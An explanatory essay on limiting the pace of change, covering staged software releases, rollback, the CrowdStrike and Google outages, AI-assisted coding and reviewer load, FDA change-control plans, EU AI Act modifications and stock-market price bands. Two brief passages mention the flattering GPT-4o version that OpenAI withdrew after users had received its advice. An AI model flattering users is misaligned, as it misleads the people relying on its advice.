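On November 11, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers turn off some addictive features. The main points listed in EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) include no limit on changes to rankings.

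## Staged releases, rollback and approval of changes

Even where no law requires it, many software companies limit their own changes, mostly by restricting their reach at first.

### From a proposed change to a full release

Suppose a travel company wants to change how its booking site calculates fares for children. An engineer first has to classify the change as routine, normal or emergency. The company has already approved routine types of change, such as renewing a security certificate, so nobody needs to give permission again. Some regulators also approve types of change in advance. The new children's fares are a normal change, which needs a colleague's review and a place in the release schedule. Fixing a security hole that someone is using to steal card numbers is an emergency change, which the company releases at once and reviews afterwards.

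The engineer then tests the new version on made-up bookings. If it passes, the company gives it to 1% of visitors, chosen at random. It compares them with a control group that keeps the old version during the same hours, because weather and school holidays also affect bookings. If both groups do equally well, the company widens the release to perhaps 10%, then 50%, then everyone. If the group with the new version does worse, the company restores the old version, which engineers call a rollback.

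ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things* describes a fast version of this schedule. Spotify releases each week's version of its app to 1% of users on Tuesday and, if nothing alarming appears, to everyone on Wednesday.

Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of the experiments on its testing platform. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since a company can also withdraw a change that makes no difference.

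A rollback restores the earlier software but does not undo what the newer version did. If the booking site overcharged 500 families, restoring the old code will not refund them. Similarly, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, users had already received its advice.

### How long the first stage has to last

If a fault hits a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the company needs

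$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A fault that hits 1 session in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 sessions to detect. If the site has a million sessions a day, a 1% stage contains 10,000, so the fault harms about 10 sessions a day. A full release would harm about 1,000.

| Share of sessions on the new version | Time to reach 3,000 sessions | Sessions harmed by then | Sessions harmed in the next four hours |
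|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 hours | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 43 minutes | 3 | 17 |
| 100% | 4 minutes | 3 | 167 |

A smaller stage reduces the harm done while people notice a fault, argue about its cause and restore the old version. It does not reduce the harm done before the fault first shows, because the fault takes the same number of sessions to appear. Staging would hardly matter if people could notice, diagnose and undo a fault in a minute.

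One failure is enough evidence only if the old version never fails in the same way. Suppose 1% of sessions already crash and the new version raises this to 1.1%, which again means one extra failure in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 86,000 sessions on the new version, even with everyone else as the control group. At the 1% stage, collecting that many takes almost nine days. One day is enough for Spotify because of its size. *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, an account by Singer, the company's head of technology, reports 777 million monthly users.

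### Harms that a short stage misses

Testing a change on more users does not help if its harm takes time to appear. A program that wastes a little memory every hour may run well for five days and crash on the sixth, so it would pass a one-day stage with any number of users. The new target Facebook adopted in 2018 would probably have passed such a stage too, because its harms took months to show.

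Small losses can also add up across releases that each look healthy, a problem Singer describes in Spotify's mobile app. Suppose a company accepts any release that slows its app by less than 1%. If 52 weekly releases each slow it by 0.9%, all of them pass, but the app ends up 59% slower.

A company can catch such drift by keeping a small group of users on the version from the start of the year and comparing everyone else with them. This gives the company the fixed reference point that a cumulative cap needs. But the group goes without a year of improvements, and the company still has to give it security fixes.

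### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures a service is allowed over a set period. If the booking site promises that 99.9% of sessions will succeed, its budget is 0.1% of sessions, or 30,000 in a 30-day month. The team may release as often as it likes while some of the budget is left. Once the budget is gone, the team may release only repairs until the service has recovered.

An outage that affects everyone uses up the month's budget in 43 minutes. The fault from the table would take 30 days to use up the budget after a full release, but would use only 1% of the budget in a 1% stage lasting a month. The budget gives teams a reason to use small stages, and it slows teams whose releases cause trouble without slowing the others.

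But the budget covers only failures that the software records. Each of GPT-4o's flattering answers would have counted as a successful session. The total also doesn't show which users the failures affect. If 1,000 blind customers each tried to open the site with a screen reader once a day for a month and failed every time, the 30,000 failures would still be within the budget.

### Files that skipped the stages

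Staging protects only against changes that go through it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to all its customers' Windows computers at once. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. So many were affected because CrowdStrike's customers, about 29,000 according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*, include many large organizations.

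CrowdStrike updated its software in two ways. It released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out "Rapid Response Content", small configuration files that told the program which suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these files are not code. They were not released in stages, and customers received them even if they had chosen to stay on an older version of the program.

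The fault had existed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new feature defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four files that used the feature accepted anything in field 21, so the program never checked it. On July 19, CrowdStrike added two sets of instructions, one of which required a specific value in field 21. When the program tried to check that value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

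The automatic check missed the error because it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike relied on that check, a stress test from March and the four files that had worked. Those four successes were weak evidence because none of the files used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not download the correction and had to be repaired by hand. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29. Releasing the file to 1,000 machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because a machine with the file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine event.

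One argument for exempting such files is that attackers may already be using a new method, and a four-hour delay would leave most customers exposed for that time. The July 19 file, though, was meant to gather data on possible new attack methods, so a delay would have done little harm. A company could keep a fast route for defences against attacks already under way and release everything else in stages.

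CrowdStrike now tests every new set of instructions and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data. It can roll back the release at any step, and customers can decide when and where their machines receive it.

Google made a similar mistake a year later, according to its own incident report. In May 2025, it released new code, one region at a time, for checking customers' usage limits. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so the fault didn't show up in any region. On June 12, someone added a policy of that kind with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The program that checks requests to Google Cloud then crashed in every region.

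Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part within 40. But one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. All its copies of the program had restarted at once and overloaded the database behind them, so recovery also needs to happen in stages.

### The case for frequent small releases

Many software engineers would object that a frequency cap makes releases more dangerous. Their best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. For years, its surveys have associated frequent releases with fewer failures. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) lists small batches among the protections that DORA's 2025 report recommends.

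Suppose a team makes 30 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault. If the team releases them together, the release has a 45% chance of containing at least one fault, and an engineer who sees a failure has 30 changes to check. Rolling back the release also removes 29 or so good changes. If the team releases each change separately, each release has a 2% chance of containing a fault, and the engineer has only one change to check and can roll it back without removing any others.

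The expected number of faults is the same either way, 0.6 a month. The share of releases that fail drops from 45% to 2% only because the same faults are spread over more releases. Small releases make faults easier to find and undo, but a lower failure rate per release does not prove that users meet fewer faults.

The argument also depends on faults showing up before the next release. If harm takes a month to appear, the engineer still has 30 changes to check after 30 daily releases. A cap on reach avoids this objection, since a team can release 30 changes a month and still give each one to 1% of users first.

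Surveys cannot show how much of the association is causal. Good automatic tests both allow teams to release often and prevent failures. A team that releases rarely because its product is fragile would not make the product sturdier by releasing daily. DORA's figures also depend on what respondents remember and choose to report.

### AI use and unstable releases

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the report found that people who used AI more also reported more unstable releases than people with similar traits and working conditions who used it less. In 2024, DORA had linked AI use to both slower delivery and unstable releases. In 2025, it linked AI use to faster delivery, but still to unstable releases.

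Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, was not surprised. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second. If that is right, the instability should fade as teams adapt. But unreliable products may also make teams keener to try AI, which could explain the association between AI use and instability.

DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes a drop in productivity during the first one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). In DORA's model, the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). A team that went from 100 changes a month to 130 would have about eight failures a month instead of five.

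The same post gives much larger figures, with incidents per pull request (a set of code changes that a developer submits for review) up 242% and monthly incidents up nearly 60%. These two figures are hard to reconcile. If both described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but the post also reports that teams with AI get more done.

Larger batches may explain some of the instability. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each new user of AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more changes to their code but published only 30% more releases. The average release would then contain about 2.2 times as many changes. In the earlier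 example, increasing a batch from 30 changes to 65 would raise its chance of containing a fault from 45% to 73%.

This is a rough inference, since many of the extra changes may belong to projects that are never released. Demirer and colleagues also did not measure software quality directly.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed a "software code deployment". The site had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

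On March 10, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. It later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

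Amazon disputed this account in a statement, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the report of a new approval rule was false and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

Much of both accounts can be true. Amazon's statement covers the outages of a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, as the wiki case shows. But the accounts directly contradict each other on the approval rule, and no published document settles which is right. CNBC, citing internal documents, reported that the senior vice president in charge planned "controlled friction" for changes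 to the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean an approval rule or something milder.

Amazon itself said that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. A small first stage would have contained that error whether the bad advice came from an AI tool or a colleague. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, makes a similar point about an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which a timing fault in automated software deleted the network address of a database service. Hall argues that people who blame every outage on AI miss the mechanisms that make outages possible.

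### Reviewers who cannot keep up

The approval rule that the Financial Times described would also be hard to follow. If a team of ten has two senior engineers and the other eight each make two AI-assisted changes a day, each senior engineer has to review eight changes a day on top of other work.

Measurements suggest that reviewers are already under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The number of finished tasks did not rise measurably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

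The software company SEP cites data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Developers merged 98% more pull requests, each pull request was 154% larger on average, and review times rose 91%. If the averages can be multiplied, reviewers had about five times as much code to read. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work and gains customers when managers worry about such figures, so the study by Chen and Stratton, which has a comparison group, is better evidence that AI agents caused the delays.

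Even a modest increase in pull requests can overwhelm a team that has little slack. If reviewers can handle ten a day and receive nine, a 23% increase brings them about eleven. The backlog then grows by one a day. After ten weeks, about 50 changes are waiting, and a new one takes a week to reach the front. Human approval now caps the frequency of changes, though nobody chose that limit, and it delays urgent changes along with trivial ones unless someone sorts the queue.

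Reviewers can also clear the queue by reading less carefully. A reviewer with five hours a day can spend 30 minutes on each of 10 changes, but only 10 minutes on each of 30. In both cases, every change would be recorded as approved by a human. When reviewers approve code they don't understand, someone can be blamed if it fails, but their approval does little to prevent the failure.

Spotify no longer requires human approval for much of its routine maintenance. It has merged more than 2.5 million automated changes, the vast majority with no human involved, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 100 years of full-time work to read them all. Engineers instead decide which types of change the system may make and which automatic checks each change must pass.

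Singer reports that in 2026 an automated upgrade of a software component passed all the checks but failed in use, affecting Spotify's users. In response, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards and expanding its ability to roll back changes. It is also scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software, so that someone who knows the system is there to notice any fault.

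## Changes approved in advance in medical devices and EU law

Spotify decides for itself which routine changes may go out without human approval, but a company that sells medical software in the United States needs the agreement of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the agency reviews most such products before they go on sale.

The FDA reviews one version of a device. Suppose it clears software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the company wants to retrain the model six times in the following year. If every retraining needs a new application, the company will probably stop retraining, and the software will work less and less well with hospitals' newer X-ray machines. But if the company can retrain without applying, hospitals may come to rely on a model that the FDA has never assessed.

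The article *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* attributes the problem to rules written when devices were updated slowly. These rules cause major trouble for a model that learns in real time, but only minor trouble for one that its maker retrains occasionally.

In a pre-approved change plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a medical device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company may then make those changes without applying again.

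### The three parts of an American plan

Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to accept such plans in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explained in a January 2025 webinar that the section covers every type of device, not only software.

For AI devices, the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It came out in August 2025 and recommends the same three parts as the FDA's edition of December 2024, which explains them in detail:

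- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes, with a reason for each. It also states whether software or people will make the changes, whether every hospital will get the same ones, and how often the company expects to make them.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks, which the company has to set in advance.
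- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose a different approach. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, the company has to follow it. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may respond with a seizure or an injunction.

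### An X-ray reader and a new machine

The feeding-tube software is one of the FDA's hypothetical examples. It moves X-rays with a probable misplaced tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend it to additional X-ray machines. The software has to perform about as well on a new machine as on the old ones.

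The FDA gives no figures for this example, so suppose the software catches 90% of misplaced tubes on the existing machines, and the plan accepts a loss of at most 3 percentage points on a new one. The company tests the new version on X-rays of misplaced tubes from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of tubes it catches has to be above 87%.

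| Misplaced tubes caught | Share | Lower end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 of 400 | 91% | 88.2% | Pass |
| 352 of 400 | 88% | 84.8% | Fail |
| 91 of 100 | 91% | 85.4% | Fail |

The version in the second row fails even though it caught more than 87% of misplaced tubes, because a model with a true rate below 87% could easily have done as well by luck. The third row has the same success rate as the first, but it fails because 100 images are too few to show that the true rate is above 87%. A rule like this gives the company a reason to collect a large test set. The plan also needs a pass mark for false alarms, since software that flagged every X-ray would catch every misplaced tube.

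If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and may not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as damaged image files. Hospitals with the old machines keep the version they have, and those with the new machine have to wait.

### Changes that need a new application

A plan cannot change what a device is for. The FDA also expects most changes to the patients or conditions that a device covers to fall outside, because it would find their safety hard to judge in advance. Its hypothetical examples show where the line runs:

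| Device | The plan covers | A new application is necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software | More X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | More smartphones with suitable cameras | A heat-sensitive camera, or a version for patients |
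| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, checked against a different standard of truth |

In the first row, the detector for collapsed lungs is as accurate as the detector for feeding tubes, but the company still has to apply. In the last row, the plan includes the change but specifies a different method of checking it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application too, so a company cannot loosen a pass mark after a model has failed it.

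In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for such plans in medical software. The principles also keep changes within the original intended use, as Al-Faruque reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

### A fixed point of comparison

The FDA recommends that companies test each new version against both the previous version and the original. The second comparison limits how much performance can be lost over many updates. If each version of the feeding-tube software only had to come within 3 points of its predecessor, five updates could lower its success rate from 90% to 75%. If each version has to come within 3 points of the original, the rate cannot fall below 87%, as long as the tests are accurate.

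Section 515C applies similar reasoning to competing products. Makers bring most AI devices for radiology to market by showing that they are equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version later changed under the plan. Otherwise, the new device could include changes that the FDA had never examined. The changed version becomes a valid comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

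Requiring a minimum average performance does not limit churn, but the FDA also asks companies whether they will run earlier patients' data through the updated model, and whether they will tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. These are questions to consider, so a company can answer no and explain why.

### How users learn of a change

The FDA recommends that a device's instructions mention the plan for changing it and warn users that updates may affect its performance, its inputs or the way people use it. After an update, the company should describe what changed, which data it used and how well the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as if they had already happened, because a doctor might then rely on an ability the device does not have.

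The FDA also asks whether users will be able to read the new instructions before an update or decline the update. A hospital that could decline would have something like a pinned version, though the guidance does not require companies to offer that choice.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that about three quarters of the plans they studied reported how users would hear of changes. Of those that did, 70% relied on revised labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on writing to customers directly, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Many plans used more than one method. Even so, a radiologist who never reopens the manual could easily miss a change, a situation Ferrario and Hatherley call update opacity.

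### Few devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues found plans for pre-approved changes for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. They called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

The work involved may be one barrier. A company has to design tests for changes it may never make, and the international regulators' group acknowledged that plans make the first application more complex for both companies and regulators. Companies that make only minor adjustments may also not need a plan, because plans only cover changes that would otherwise require a new application. FDA official Jessica Paulsen stressed this limit in October 2025, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *PCCPs*.

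A second review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, counted 170 devices of all kinds with change control plans by April 2026. These included only 34 of the roughly 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. But 22 of the 34 received clearance in 2025, so use of the plans is growing from a low base.

Both reviews found gaps in what the public can read. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for (the list of changes, the protocol, the notification plan and the impact assessment) in 72% of plans. The radiology review scored public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the average score was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the company retrained the model.

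The plans themselves may be complete despite these gaps, because companies may leave trade secrets out of public summaries. The FDA sees the full document, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software does not, so it may be unable to find out what would trigger an update.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the same idea beyond medicine. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

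Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to the performance or other aspects of a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

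Suppose the provider of the hiring software plans to retrain it every month on new applications. Its documentation says that accuracy will stay above 85% and sets a maximum difference between the error rates for men and women. A retrained version within those bounds needs no new assessment. If the provider starts selling the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the software needs a new assessment because the provider had not planned for that purpose.

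The EU and American systems differ mainly in who accepts the plan. In the US, an FDA reviewer can object to a vague plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU's Act, the provider does its own assessment for hiring software and most other uses on the high-risk list, so it can write a generous plan and approve it too. Authorities can still demand the documentation later and act if the system breaks the rules. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the product's own safety law determines whether an outside body takes part.

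These duties do not bind high-risk systems yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid large changes, including some that would improve the system.

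### What a limit on pace would add

Both systems restrict which changes a company may make and how well the product must work afterwards, but neither limits the number of updates. The FDA asks how often the company expects to update the product, and accepts that this may range from once a year or less to continuously. A company could therefore release a retrained model every day if each version passed its tests.

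A good test can stop a harmful update, while a frequency cap of one update a quarter would let it through if it were the only one that quarter. A cap is useful mainly for faults that the test misses.

Suppose a new version of the feeding-tube software passes, but in everyday use it catches only 86% of misplaced tubes instead of 90%. The hospitals that use it together see 100 misplaced tubes a week, so the software now misses 14 a week instead of 10. Even if someone checks every case, the company needs about 480 cases, or five weeks, for an 80% chance of telling this decline from bad luck. By then, with weekly updates, it would have several changes to suspect. A staged release would expose fewer patients, but collecting the 480 cases would take longer.

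Recall records suggest that some faults take much longer to detect. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 950 AI devices found 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization and the rest later. The study counted from each device's authorization, so these figures overstate detection times if later updates introduced some of the faults.

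A cap would also make the tests harder to pass by luck. A version that really catches 87% of misplaced tubes, which is exactly the limit, has about a 2.5% chance of passing the test in the example. If the company retrains and tests ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. If it reuses the same images, developers gradually learn what works on that set. The FDA asks companies how they will guard against this, and making fewer attempts would be one way.

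How much a cap would hinder a company depends on the device. A limit of four updates a year would hardly affect a company that retrains once a year. A device that learns continuously would have to keep its model fixed between releases, which removes much of the reason for continuous learning but gives the company a definite version to test. A hospital that replaced its X-ray machines just after an update might wait three months for software that works with them. The cap would need exceptions for urgent repairs and for rollback, which the FDA already suggests companies consider in their plans.

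The FDA could try limiting update frequency without a new law. A company could write a maximum frequency into its protocol instead of an expected one, and once the FDA authorized the plan, updating more often would count as a departure from it.

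## Choosing the size of a limit

Anyone who sets a maximum pace of change in a plan has to justify the number. One way to choose that number is to work backwards from the largest error people can tolerate until someone corrects it.

Suppose people can tolerate a displacement of *X*, meaning that a value ends up *X* away from where it should be. If a harmful change takes *d* days to notice and *u* days to undo, the value can keep moving the wrong way for *d* + *u* days. The largest safe daily step is therefore

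$$\text{daily step cap} = \frac{X}{d+u}$$

With *X* = 10%, *d* = 14 and *u* = 6, the cap is 10% / 20 = 0.5% a day. These figures are hypothetical. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the value moves by the full cap in the wrong direction every day.

### Faster detection or a tighter cap

If people notice the harm after 7 days instead of 14, the value moves only 6.5% before they undo the change. Lowering the cap to 0.325% a day would have the same effect, but unlike faster detection, it would make every large improvement take about 50% longer.

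A tighter cap helps even less if people notice a change only once it reaches a certain size. Suppose nobody notices until the value has moved 7%, and undoing the change still takes 6 days.

| | Daily cap | Noticed at | Noticed after | Displacement when undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5% | 7% | 14 days | 10% |
| Half the cap | 0.25% | 7% | 28 days | 8.5% |
| An alarm twice as sensitive | 0.5% | 3.5% | 7 days | 6.5% |

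Halving the cap doubles the detection time, because smaller steps are harder to see.

The value of *d* should come from slow cases. If people usually notice a fault within 14 days but one fault in ten takes 44, a cap that covers the slow faults is 10% / (44 + 6) = 0.2% a day. The correction also has to be exempt from the cap. Otherwise, even with *d* at 14 days, a setting that has moved 10% will need another 20 days to return. If the operator can freeze the system as soon as someone notices a problem, *u* drops out of the formula, and the cap for a *d* of 14 days can rise to about 0.7% a day.

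### Drift and the fixed reference

A value that rises 0.5% every day never breaks the step cap, but it is 16% higher after 30 days and about six times as high after a year. The formula relies on someone noticing within 14 days, and people may not notice a drift when each day looks much like the day before.

A cumulative cap covers that case. If the value may rise at most 15% above its January 1 level, it must stop rising after 28 days of maximum increases, even if no one has noticed.

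This works only if the operator cannot move the reference. An operator who could reset it every month could raise the value by 15% each time, and so more than fivefold in a year. The power to reset should therefore belong to someone who answers to the people affected, such as a regulator or a users' panel, and who must give reasons publicly. Never resetting the reference also causes problems. If costs rise 3% a year, a price that only keeps up with them will use up a 15% allowance in just under five years.

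### Price bands on American stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have used limits of this kind for years and publish the results. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a study by economists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on May 6, 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. prices. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

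That June, the exchanges began pausing trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. But the pause began only after a trade had gone through at such a price, so one mistaken order could halt trading in a healthy company.

In April 2013 they began to replace these pauses with price bands. The website of the LULD Plan, short for Limit Up/Limit Down, describes the current mechanism:

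- The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average is at least 1% away, and no more than once every 30 seconds.
- For shares above $3, the band is 5% on either side for large companies and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.
- If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. The same applies when the highest bid reaches the top.
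- If orders remain after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

In 2025, prices reached this 15-second stage 97,195 times, and 10,763 pauses followed, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). About 89% of the episodes ended without a pause. Software operators could copy the two stages by briefly holding an unusual change and freezing the system only if the problem persists. Their hold would need to last longer than 15 seconds, which is enough time for trading computers but far too short for a person to notice a problem.

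Because the reference moves with the price, the bands do not stop a steady fall. A share that loses 3% every five minutes would fall 31% in an hour without touching a 5% band. A separate rule, closer to a cumulative cap, halts the whole market if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close.

The evidence on the bands' early effects is mixed. Moise and Flaherty found fewer pauses than under the 2010 rule for large companies' shares but more for smaller ones, and no overall drop in cancelled trades. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites other SEC research that found a decrease in extreme, short-lived volatility. The order also suggests that bad reference prices could explain the extra pauses. When a share opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes as the reference price, which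 could be far from a realistic price. The exchanges later switched to the previous day's closing price, and the number of pauses dropped significantly even though the width of the bands hadn't changed.

### August 24, 2015, and the changes that followed

The bands faced a severe test on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened after a sell-off in Asia. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other securities, fell especially far. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, other safeguards delayed trading in nearly half of the securities that the funds held. Traders therefore had trouble working out what the funds were worth, and 19% of the funds fell by 20% or more.

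Trading was paused 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the funds' pauses to a jump in trading volume while the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back.

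The limits may have made matters worse. ICI, the American fund industry's trade body, pointed out that exchanges could use different rules for reopening after a pause. The bands also halved in width at 9:45 a.m., and a group of trading firms and fund managers later told the SEC that this had hindered the recovery.

The exchanges changed the reopening process first. Since November 2017, trading in a paused share can resume only after its main exchange holds an auction. If the exchange extends the auction, it widens the range of permitted prices step by step.

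In 2019, the SEC let the exchanges stop doubling the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day. More than 21% of all limit events and pauses had come in the five minutes after the bands narrowed. The exchanges' data suggested that the change could quadruple such events for ordinary shares at the open, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt their quotes. The SEC said the decision balanced the "dual objectives" of preventing extreme swings and letting prices adjust to news. It asked for an analysis afterwards. The same order made the bands permanent after six years as a pilot and approved quarterly statistics, a yearly review and special reports after major events. In the review for 2025, the LULD Operating Committee saw no need to change the widths, although pauses had risen 22.5% in a year.

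For overnight trading, the exchanges chose a simpler limit. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the band stays fixed all night and is based on two prices, the official closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m. It runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and its last price at 7:45 p.m. is $55, it can trade between $40 and $66 overnight.

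The exchanges chose 20% because existing overnight trading venues already used it and a single figure is easy to understand; they did not derive it from a formula. They plan to collect data under this temporary rule and then propose a permanent one, probably with moving bands. The SEC approved the temporary bands in August, in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Trading is due to begin late on December 6, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

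### Whether a nearby limit attracts trading

A trader who fears being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models it for market-wide halts and reports that market data support the model. It finds that volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices accelerated before reaching the limit. A study of Taiwan, *The magnet effect of price limits*, found clear acceleration towards the daily upper limit but only weak evidence for the lower one.

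*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (2018) found the opposite in 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges, where trading slowed as prices approached the threshold. The length of the halt may explain much of the disagreement, since a trader has less reason to rush if she can trade again within minutes. Long freezes in other fields could cause a similar rush. For example, a software team that isn't allowed to release anything in January might release unfinished work in December.

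### Which changes to limit, and for whom

A one-way limit suits cases where everyone agrees which direction is bad, as with a rising bill. It doesn't restrict welcome changes, but operators may start high, as happened with Germany's noon price jump. A two-way limit is safer when a change in either direction can hurt people, as when software moves a worker's shift earlier or later. But it also slows corrections, as it did in August 2015.

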